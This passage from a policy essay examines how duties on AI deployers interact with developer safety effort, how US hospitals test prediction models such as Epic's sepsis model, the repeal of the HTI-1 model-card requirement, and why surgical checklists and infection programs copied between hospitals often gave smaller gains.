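Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. In the model, the specialist always meets the requirement or leaves the market, whereas in New York an employer could decide that it was exempt, post nothing and have little reason to expect enforcement. A vendor would be unwise to cut its testing and rely on such employers to make up the difference. Local Law 144 also requires employers to publish a number without setting a minimum that a vendor could exploit. Poor enforcement probably kept the law from backfiring in this way, but it also removed much of the law's benefit.

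The model also treats the two firms' effort as interchangeable, which seems to me its weakest assumption. The software company behind the booking assistant can test it with messages about chest pain, but it cannot examine the model developer's training data. Laufer similarly writes that a downstream company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. The formulas can raise the cost of the specialist's effort, but they cannot represent a task that only the developer can do. If the developer neglected such a task, the specialist could not meet a strict downstream rule and would have to leave the market or find another supplier. The paper also leaves out cases where the specialist's changes make the model less safe, which worry Williams and colleagues most.

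A weak duty on deployers can backfire only if developers would invest in safety without any rules, because a developer that already does nothing cannot do less. Parents might pay extra for a safer toy, which gives its maker a reason to invest. Hiring tools are different because employers buy them, while the people a biased tool harms are applicants. Employers might still value fairness, if only to avoid lawsuits, but where buyers do not care about a particular harm, there is no voluntary safety investment for a weak duty to displace.

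The main results involve one developer and one specialist. A large model developer sells to thousands of companies in many industries and countries, so it is unlikely to make a shared model less safe because one city has regulated one use of it. An EU-wide rule covering many uses could more plausibly have that effect. Competition also matters, but Laufer and colleagues leave it for future work. If employers can choose among several vendors, a legal duty gives them a reason to prefer one that supplies a proper audit, which could increase effort upstream. The model includes only a weak form of this pressure, in the row where the specialist must reach 0.60 and the developer contributes 0.05 because the specialist would otherwise quit. Interview studies of AI companies suggest that the pressure exists, since practitioners got more support for safety work when customers asked for it.

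Finally, it is hard to judge in advance whether a requirement is weak. In the model, a requirement is weak if it is no higher than what the firms would have done anyway, and there is only one such level. Real companies vary, so a requirement of 0.40 would be weak for a careful pair of firms but strong for a careless pair that would otherwise have reached 0.20. Regulators usually write minimum standards with careless firms in mind, and whether such a standard improved safety overall would depend on how many firms of each kind there were.

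Researchers could look for backfiring directly by comparing what vendors do before and after a downstream duty takes effect. Hiring tools would be a good place to start, if vendors disclosed how much bias testing they did before 2023 and how much they do now for customers in New York and elsewhere. The city could also bring vendors into its law without claiming power over companies outside its borders, by allowing employers to use a hiring tool only if their contract requires the vendor to give the auditor the records needed for the audit.

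## Prediction models in US hospitals

Hospitals, like New York's employers, often depend on software that only the vendor can examine closely. Many use prediction models, which estimate from a patient's record the likelihood of events such as an infection, a readmission or a missed appointment. National surveys have asked American hospitals whether they test these models. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that sell electronic record systems to supply 31 facts about each model they provide. The government has decided to end that requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because it saw no evidence that hospitals used the facts.

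### Why hospitals need to test models on their own patients

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when staff catch it early. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic built the original version from the records of three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

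Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than the places that supplied its training data. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
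|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and about seven in eight of those patients did not have sepsis. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843 cases it caught, and those were the patients an alert could have helped most.

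Researchers often summarize a model like this with one number, the area under the curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Differences between the patients may explain some of the drop, and so may the different definitions of sepsis that Epic and the researchers used.

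These results are now mainly of historical interest because Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

A hospital would need to test a model itself even if the model distinguished sick patients from healthy ones equally well everywhere. At Michigan the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of other patients, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. Suppose another hospital had the same two rates, but only 2% of its patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% at Michigan. Among 1,000 patients the model would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about 167, so only 4% of its alerts would be correct. Staff who see about 25 alerts for every correct one may soon stop responding to them.

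Testing for accuracy can also miss bias. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter to federal health officials, cites a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool treated high health costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. A hospital could have confirmed that the tool predicted costs well without noticing the bias. To find it, the hospital would have had to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were.

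### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that about 65% of the hospitals used prediction models. Of those users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

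The federal office responsible for health information technology helps to fund the survey, and its researchers have published figures for the following year. According to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier by their count. They also separated hospitals that tested most or all of their models from those that tested only some:

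| Practice among hospitals using predictive AI | Most or all models | Some or a few models | Any models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Tested accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Tested for bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Tested for bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

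Nong and colleagues' results for 2023 nearly match the first column for that year, so they probably count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. "Fewer than half of hospitals tested for bias" and "nearly three-quarters of hospitals tested for bias" can therefore both fairly describe the same survey. The stricter figure is more useful for judging safety, because a hospital that tests one model out of ten still doesn't know how the other nine perform.

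Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing at least one model hardly changed, but the share testing most or all of their models for accuracy rose by eight percentage points, and the share testing most or all for bias rose by thirteen. The improvement seems to have come mainly from hospitals that already did some testing.

Few hospitals said they did no testing, but in 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested, either another department tested them or the hospital did not test them.

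These figures probably make hospitals look somewhat better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size, but they could not correct for how much a hospital cares about the subject. The answers are also self-reported, like those of the Australian businesses. A hospital that compared a month of alerts with its records and one that repeated the whole Michigan study could both say they had tested for accuracy.

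### Which hospitals test, and why

Nong and colleagues found that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test for both accuracy and bias than hospitals that bought models. In the 2024 data, local testing was more common at medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals, members of hospital systems, and customers of the leading record vendor. It was less common at government-owned hospitals and at critical access hospitals, which are small and far from other hospitals.

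Hospitals that buy prediction models test them locally less often than hospitals that build their own, even though a model designed for patients elsewhere needs a local test more. This suggests that capacity is a large part of the explanation, because building a model takes data scientists and usable data, and a hospital that has both can test a model fairly easily. The gap is therefore better evidence that organizations are unable to test than is the small difference between large and small organizations in Australia.

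Hospitals that don't test their prediction models may lack the capacity, or they may believe that testing is the vendor's job. In 2022, the California Attorney General opened an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, according to the California Department of Justice. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check of whether this reduced bias. These replies could reflect a belief that testing is the vendor's job, but a hospital with no data scientists also has few alternatives to relying on the vendor. Offering free testing to a random selection of small hospitals would help separate the two explanations, since hospitals that lacked only capacity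 should accept.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model precisely, much like small employers auditing a hiring tool in New York. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year, 70 of them develop sepsis, and the model catches a third of those cases. The margin of error from chance alone is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 22% to 44%. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the margin is less than two points. Testing for bias is harder still. If ten of the 70 patients are Black, one more missed case lowers the detection rate for Black patients by ten points. Pooling records from several hospitals would give a more precise estimate, but it could hide problems at a single hospital.

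The hospitals least able to test prediction models are also less likely to use them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used them, compared with 86% of hospitals belonging to a system. The rates were 50% for critical access hospitals and 80% for others. This limits how many patients are exposed to an untested model, but use is growing among the smaller hospitals. In rural hospitals it rose from 48% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, a faster increase than in urban ones.

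Nong thinks policymakers should make sure every hospital can evaluate the models it uses, and the study mentions financial incentives, technical support and stronger regulatory oversight as ways to do so. Of these, technical support most directly addresses a shortage of skilled staff. If regulators only required evaluation, a hospital without a data scientist still could not do it.

### Monitoring after launch

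A test before launch shows only how well a model worked at the time. A hospital may later open a cancer ward, change how doctors record symptoms or install an update from the vendor. Any of these can make the model less accurate without producing an error message. In 2024, 42% of hospitals that used predictive AI did not report monitoring most or all of their models after launch.

Monitoring a model is also harder than repeating its first test, because a useful alert can change the patient's outcome. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient gets antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop full sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that counted only alerts and diagnoses could conclude that a helpful model had stopped working. The hospital also needs to record what staff did after each alert, and why.

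Responsibility for this work is often unclear. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Hospitals most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%) and least often named information technology staff (41%). Several groups can bring different expertise, but each may also assume that another is doing the evaluation. The survey does not show which happens more often.

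A Medicare pilot in six states shows how useful such records can be. AI vendors in the pilot help decide in advance whether Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. Some of those requests may have needed a person's judgment, so this is not an error rate. But without a record of both decisions, nobody could have known how much the human review mattered.

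### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The federal government tried to give hospitals better information by regulating their suppliers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and nearly all of them use it. In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that added conditions for decision support, the part of a record system that advises staff on a patient's care (ONC, 2024).

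The conditions covered any tool that learns patterns from training data to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. Vendors did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether the tool was fair, appropriate, valid and effective, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. ONC calls each piece of information a "source attribute", and the set of 31 works much like a model card that vendors must complete.

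The facts include who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. They also include how the vendor will maintain it and whether it uses demographic data such as race or age. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors had until 31 December 2024 to provide these facts in plain language, either on the screen or through a link in the record system. HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

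A hospital in 2018 might have learned from such facts how Epic defined sepsis, where the sepsis model's training data came from and what results Epic had obtained. A careful reader could have seen reasons to doubt that the results would hold at Michigan. But no vendor document could have contained the figure of 0.63, because nobody had yet tested the model there. Such facts help a hospital decide which tools to test first and what to look for, but the hospital still needs to run the tests.

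HTI-1 also did not require anyone at a hospital to open the information that it made vendors put within a few clicks of every user. Guidance reaches deployers only if they receive it and read it, and the rule ensured only that they received it.

### The government's case for removing them

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the 31 facts and the duty to manage risks. ONC gives several arguments for the rule in the Federal Register (2025), and they vary greatly in quality.

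ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of the required information. It also knew of no public evidence that the requirement had benefited patients, for instance by leading a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable.

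ONC relied on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents vendors of record systems, to explain why clinicians would not read the facts. The vendors said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background. They may well be right, since they watch people use their products, but they also pay the cost of complying. They wrote the letter on 16 April 2025, three and a half months after the facts became available.

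ONC also withdrew the forecast it had made when it adopted HTI-1, that better choices among sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It wrote that it understood the expected benefits were "not being realized", because it had found no published research showing that the facts had improved how hospitals evaluate AI. However, one year is a short time to judge a ten-year forecast, and a lack of studies doesn't show that the facts had no effect.

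The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. HTI-1 applied to vendors of certified record systems but not to other technology companies selling similar tools to hospitals, and ONC acknowledged that it had no authority over those companies. Many hospitals buy from both. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from their record vendor and 52% had models from another outside company. A hospital comparing two sepsis models might therefore have received 31 facts about one but only marketing material about the other.

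ONC also argued that the requirements were a burden that held back innovation, and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order on AI. The order told agencies to review rules that hindered American leadership in AI, whether or not anyone read the information those rules produced, so it may have mattered more than the evidence about use.

### Objections and the final rule

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, objected in February 2026. The California Department of Justice wrote that health care providers had told its investigators how important it was to get clear information from vendors. It also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In a March 2025 survey with just over 150 responses, about 90% rated transparency about AI important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including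 Kaiser Permanente.

This is good evidence that hospitals want information, but weak evidence that they used the 31 facts. People readily agree that transparency is important, and members of a coalition for responsible AI are especially likely to say so. The California inquiry also began more than two years before the facts became available. The 36 health systems are stronger evidence because they did some work, but using a model card's format does not prove that the card changed a decision.

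Bonta's other replies do not depend on how many people read the facts. He argued that ONC could have improved them if hospitals found them hard to use, and that its lack of power over other companies was no reason to stop regulating the vendors that nearly every hospital uses. He added that removing the facts would move the burden to hospitals, because federal law requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age. New York's employers are in a similar position, since they have a legal duty concerning a tool while the vendor has the information.

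ONC published the final version of HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule eliminates the AI model cards. The $1.55 billion in that title is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, not only from removing the model cards. As of early December 2026, vendors must still comply with the old requirements until the 28th.

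The agency did scale back other proposed cuts. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed 14. The rule still removed the 31 facts, even though a large majority of the public comments on them opposed their removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

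### Unused, unusable or too new

The argument over HTI-5 conflates three claims: that hospitals did not use the facts, could not use them, and had too little time to start. Each claim would justify a different decision. If hospitals could read the facts but chose to ignore them, it was reasonable to cut them. If the facts were too technical, ONC should have rewritten them or paid for people to interpret them. If they were merely new, ONC should have waited.

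ONC established only that nobody had published evidence of hospitals using the facts. This doesn't show that the facts went unused, because hospitals have little reason to publish such evidence. Vendors could probably have supplied it. In the same proposal, ONC quotes vendors' usage counts for another function of their software, including 66 million medications that Epic's customers checked against incoming records in 2024, but it gives no similar count for the 31 facts. There are also some signs of use. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide to clinical AI, includes the facts in a checklist for hospitals considering a new tool, and reports that the requirement led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards.

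Whether hospitals could use the facts depended on who was reading them. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data and should not have to. But some commenters on HTI-5 pointed out that the real readers were the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. They work over weeks, and two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI had a committee for this work before the facts became available. The vendors' letter was about clinicians during care and says little about those committees. In a small hospital with no committee or data scientist, the facts may really have been unusable, since nobody could run the tests that the facts would prompt.

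When ONC made its proposal, even the earliest hospitals had had record systems containing the facts for less than a year, because the systems only began to arrive at the start of 2025. Most hospitals had already chosen prediction models by then, since 71% were using some in 2024. A hospital has little reason to read about a tool it bought years ago until it considers a replacement or a major update. By the final rule, however, almost 22 months had passed since the systems began to arrive, and hospitals that bought new tools in that period had good reason to read the facts. The lack of published research is unsurprising even after 22 months, but by then ONC could have asked twenty hospital committees what they had done with the facts.

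This evidence makes it believable that clinicians rarely read the facts during care, but it does not prove that hospitals as organizations had no use for them. The hospital surveys cannot settle the second claim, but the 2024 round is a useful baseline because it ended that September, three months before the vendors' deadline. A later round could show whether testing rose faster among hospitals that got their models from certified vendors than among those that got them elsewhere.

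Vendors' logs would be more direct evidence, especially if they recorded the month of each view and the viewer's job. A rise in views by committee members through 2025 and 2026 would suggest that hospitals had needed time. Frequent views that never led to a test or a rejected purchase would suggest that the facts were hard to act on. If hardly anyone viewed the facts, even when choosing a new tool, ONC's conclusion would have been right.

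### Asking for the facts by contract

After 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 facts into the purchase agreement and requesting them again with every update. It also points out that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, and that no federal rule will require the vendor to keep monitoring a tool's performance after a hospital starts using it.

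Contracts will also show demand for the facts better than any survey, because a hospital that asks for them may have to accept a higher price or a delay. If large hospital systems insist on the facts, ONC was wrong about their value. A lack of requests from small hospitals would be harder to interpret, because an independent rural hospital has little power to change a record vendor's standard contract and may have nobody who knows which facts to request. Vendors have already assembled the facts for their existing tools, so they could keep giving them to every customer at little extra cost.

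## Surgical checklists and infection control copied from one hospital to another

When US regulators made vendors supply 31 facts about each prediction model, nobody had shown that this would improve care. By contrast, a surgical checklist and a program against bloodstream infections had impressive results before most hospitals adopted them. Hospitals that copied them often saw smaller gains, or gains that they could not trace to the practice. Researchers still disagree about whether these hospitals copied the practices poorly or the first results overstated the benefits.

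### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia ("sign in"), before the first incision ("time out") and before the patient leaves the operating room ("sign out"). Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has an allergy, while others make team members talk to one another. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose.

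Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

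Besides the checklist, each of these hospitals had a local project leader, the backing of its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care fell short, sent a training video, held a conference call and visited in person. Each hospital used between one and four operating rooms for the study, so the local team had few people to persuade.

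The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues thought staff who used the checklist in one room would carry its habits into the next, which ruled out assigning it to rooms at random. Something else that changed during the year could therefore explain part of the improvement. They considered this unlikely because the study was short and American surgical data for 2007 showed no similar change. There were also few deaths, fewer than 60 in the first period and about 30 in the second.

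It is also unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital in a high-income country, the share was 94% both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Team introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have caused this drop, or it may have been unrelated to the checklist. The improvement at a hospital in a poorer country is easier to explain. Complications there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%.

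### The checklist in Ontario

Health systems adopted surgical checklists without waiting for a second study. Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programs when the results came out. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted". From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

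*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals. The first ended three months before the hospital introduced a checklist, and the second began three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
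| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Evidence that staff used the checklist | Six measured steps, all done for 57% of patients | Hospitals' own reports, mostly 99% or 100% |

Both of the Ontario changes could be due to chance. No single hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more.

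The compliance figures in the last row are for large community hospitals in the first half of 2013, about two years after the last period that Urbach and colleagues compared. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how often staff used the checklist during the study.

### Why the Ontario result was smaller

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Gawande argued that the Ontario study was too small to detect the benefit, partly because a fifth of the operations were on eyes, and eye surgery is rarely fatal. He helped develop the checklist, so he is not a neutral critic, but the arithmetic partly supports him. About 755 patients would have died in the second period at the earlier death rate, compared with about 690 at the later, lower rate. If the checklist prevented those roughly 65 deaths in three months, it was well worth the few minutes it takes.

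The same arithmetic counts against the original result. If deaths had fallen by 47%, as they did in the eight hospitals, there would have been about 350 fewer deaths, a difference the study was easily large enough to detect. Its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have had a useful benefit, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

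Gawande also thought Urbach and colleagues had measured too soon. He cited a program at 74 American veterans' hospitals that gave surgical teams a day of training. Deaths began to fall after three months and kept falling for a year, a reduction of 18% compared with other hospitals. Yet the eight original hospitals began collecting their results in the first week of checklist use, and Urbach and colleagues found much the same result when they measured over longer and shorter periods. If time matters, it is probably because a large health system needs longer to get surgical teams to use a checklist properly.

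The most popular explanation is that staff did not use the checklist as intended. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote that "gaming is universal" and that Ontario's staff had probably not used the checklist. Gawande pointed to the United Kingdom, where nearly all hospitals said they had adopted it but observers saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. He also blamed a lack of team training in Ontario. That claim is harder to accept without qualification, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported an educational program or other special effort, although some of these may have been minor.

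Urbach and colleagues replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might not work. They thought the first study had overstated the checklist's effect, because halving deaths was more than its parts could achieve together and exceeded earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths are preventable. Many of the items had also been standard in North American hospitals for years.

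Another of their arguments is weaker, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled every eligible patient in the study rooms, whether or not the team completed the checklist. The argument is that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only patients who had the full checklist will make it look better than it is. The Ontario study also has the design that its authors criticize, a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

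The best reason to expect a smaller benefit in Ontario is that its hospitals had less to gain. In the four original hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the clear improvement in survival came from the other four hospitals, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario might well have seen only a modest benefit even if every team had followed the checklist fully.

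Urbach and colleagues rightly complained that people were too quick to blame poor implementation. If supporters of a practice can blame every disappointing result on poor use, no result will ever count against it. To avoid this, researchers need to measure both how teams use the checklist and what happens to the patients in the same operations. Nobody did this in Ontario. A project report from AHRQ (2024), the US agency for research on health care quality, found a link between always stopping at all three points and complications averted. That is encouraging, but teams that always stop may also be more careful in other ways.

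### Ticked boxes and spoken items

Observations of operations elsewhere show that hospital records can be a poor guide to actual use of the checklist. The most direct study of copying comes from Auckland, home to one of the eight original hospitals. In *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) observed 100 operations at that hospital and 100 at a similar one nearby that had introduced the checklist independently.

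| Part of the checklist | Done at the original hospital | Done at the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 96% | 31% |
| Time out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign out | 22% | 9% |

When teams at the neighbouring hospital did use the checklist, more of the people in the room took part than at the original hospital. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading it, whereas nurses always led it at the original hospital. Even the original hospital skipped the sign out in most operations.

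*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen et al., 2025) compared video of 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist's items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. On the local list of 28 items, that means about 25 were ticked but only about 13 were mentioned. The list appeared only on a computer screen, and one nurse was responsible for ticking off the items.

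The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so a nurse's silent equipment check did not count. This probably exaggerates the problem for technical checks, but not for items meant to start a conversation. The staff had also agreed to the filming and may have been more careful than usual. The study covered only one operating room, but the pattern is common. In *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases, but the share they completed varied widely.

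The Copenhagen teams held a time out in every operation, but on average they covered only 47% of its items. A hospital that reports one yes or no per operation, as Ontario's did, would record that as perfect compliance. Ontario's hospitals could therefore have reported 99% compliance honestly without measuring how much of the checklist their teams completed.

Checking whether staff take part in the surgical checklist might be more useful than counting ticked boxes, according to practitioners interviewed for *Refining successful implementation strategies for the surgical safety checklist in high-income contexts*. However, this requires someone to observe the staff.

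### How paperwork separates from practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why records and practice can differ for years without anyone intending to deceive. Organizations depend on outsiders such as governments, funders and customers, who expect them to have certain rules and procedures. Adopting these earns trust, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, an organization can keep it on paper, let staff work as before and avoid looking closely at the difference. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and it explains much symbolic compliance.

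Ontario's reporting rule required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance but did not fund anyone to check the figures. The person who supplied them was often an operating room nurse, who could tick a box but might not be able to make a senior surgeon stop and listen. A hospital that reported 60% would have looked dangerous beside neighbours reporting 99%, even if it was the only one counting properly. The rule therefore rewarded high figures, although nobody has shown that Ontario's hospitals inflated theirs.

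Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this idea to AI after reviewing disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that model cards and similar documents reduce risk only if people use them to make decisions, such as whether to launch a system or how to respond when it fails. Documents written afterwards to satisfy a rule can become rituals, and too much irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none because it hides the risks that matter. Engineers at Challenger's contractor had warned about launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues therefore want organizations to agree in advance which findings will stop a release. Their evidence comes mainly from other industries, and they accept that whether AI documentation reduces risk still needs testing.

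### Catheter infections in Michigan

Intensive care patients often have a central line, a tube into a large vein that delivers drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection. The Keystone project in Michigan tried to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units with a checklist of five practices, including washing hands before inserting the line.

Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results in 2006. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months, and the median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A 2010 follow-up found an average of 1.1 after three years in the 90 units still taking part.

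Like the surgical study, the original evaluation had no control group, but later studies did. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods et al., 2013) cites a randomized trial in which hospitals using the program reduced infections faster than the general downward trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. The program's effect on infections therefore has better support than its effect on survival.

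News of a cheap checklist that saved lives spread quickly, but the checklist was only one part of the program. *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control* lists others. Hospitals first trained staff to recognize hazards and work as a team. They put all the supplies for inserting a line on one cart, so that nobody had to fetch a sterile drape or do without one. Staff discussed every day whether each patient still needed the line. They also had permission to stop any colleague who skipped a step, so a nurse could stop a doctor.

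In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues examined why the program had succeeded. They thought much of its effect was social. The units formed a close network, and a unit that ignored the program risked standing out among its peers. The program's leaders persuaded doctors and nurses that infections were a problem they could solve, when many had regarded them as unavoidable in intensive care. Regular infection figures made it hard for a unit to believe it was doing well when it was not. As *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* recounts, Dixon-Woods and her colleagues criticized early accounts for spreading the myth that a "simple checklist" alone explained the success.

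This explanation came after the event, and nobody tested it by running the program with and without each part. Spain came closest to such a test. It first concentrated on the checklist, and infections fell only after hospitals introduced the full program. The extra time may also have helped, but the result is what one would expect if the checklist needed the other parts.

### Copying Michigan in England

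England ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections from central lines fell by 60% in adult units. But units joined in stages, and infections also fell in those that had not yet started, so it is unclear how much of the drop the program caused.

The improvement outside the program has at least two possible explanations. The government had been pressing English hospitals to reduce infections for years, so rates might have fallen without the program. Or units waiting to join may have known about the program's measures and adopted them early, in which case a comparison with those units would hide some of the program's effect.

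Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied 17 units that joined the program and two that did not. Their findings favour the first explanation. In 11 of the 17, the program changed little except data collection. They also saw good practice in the two units outside it. Whether a unit had joined was therefore a poor guide to how it inserted and cared for its lines. An evaluation that counted participating units would have recorded high adoption, even though most of them had changed little for patients.

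The infection counts were also hard to compare, because units differed a good deal in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that took fewer blood samples would tend to find fewer infections, and could look safer than one that tested more. England responded by setting up a standard national system for counting infections, which was still publishing results more than a decade later.

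### Essential and adaptable parts

A practice can change to suit a new setting as long as it keeps its *essential part*, the core components that produce the effect. Everything else is its *adaptable part*. The language of a surgical checklist is adaptable, for example. Haynes and colleagues had the checklist translated where necessary and let hospitals fit it into their own routines.

The essential part is much harder to identify. If the checklist works by ensuring patients get their antibiotics on time, a hospital could automate that step and drop the introductions, but if it works by getting a nervous junior nurse to speak up, the introductions may be essential. Of the two Auckland hospitals, the original completed far more of the checklist, while its neighbour involved more of the people in the room. We can't tell which copied the checklist more faithfully without knowing whether the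 items or the conversation prevent harm, and the study did not measure harm.

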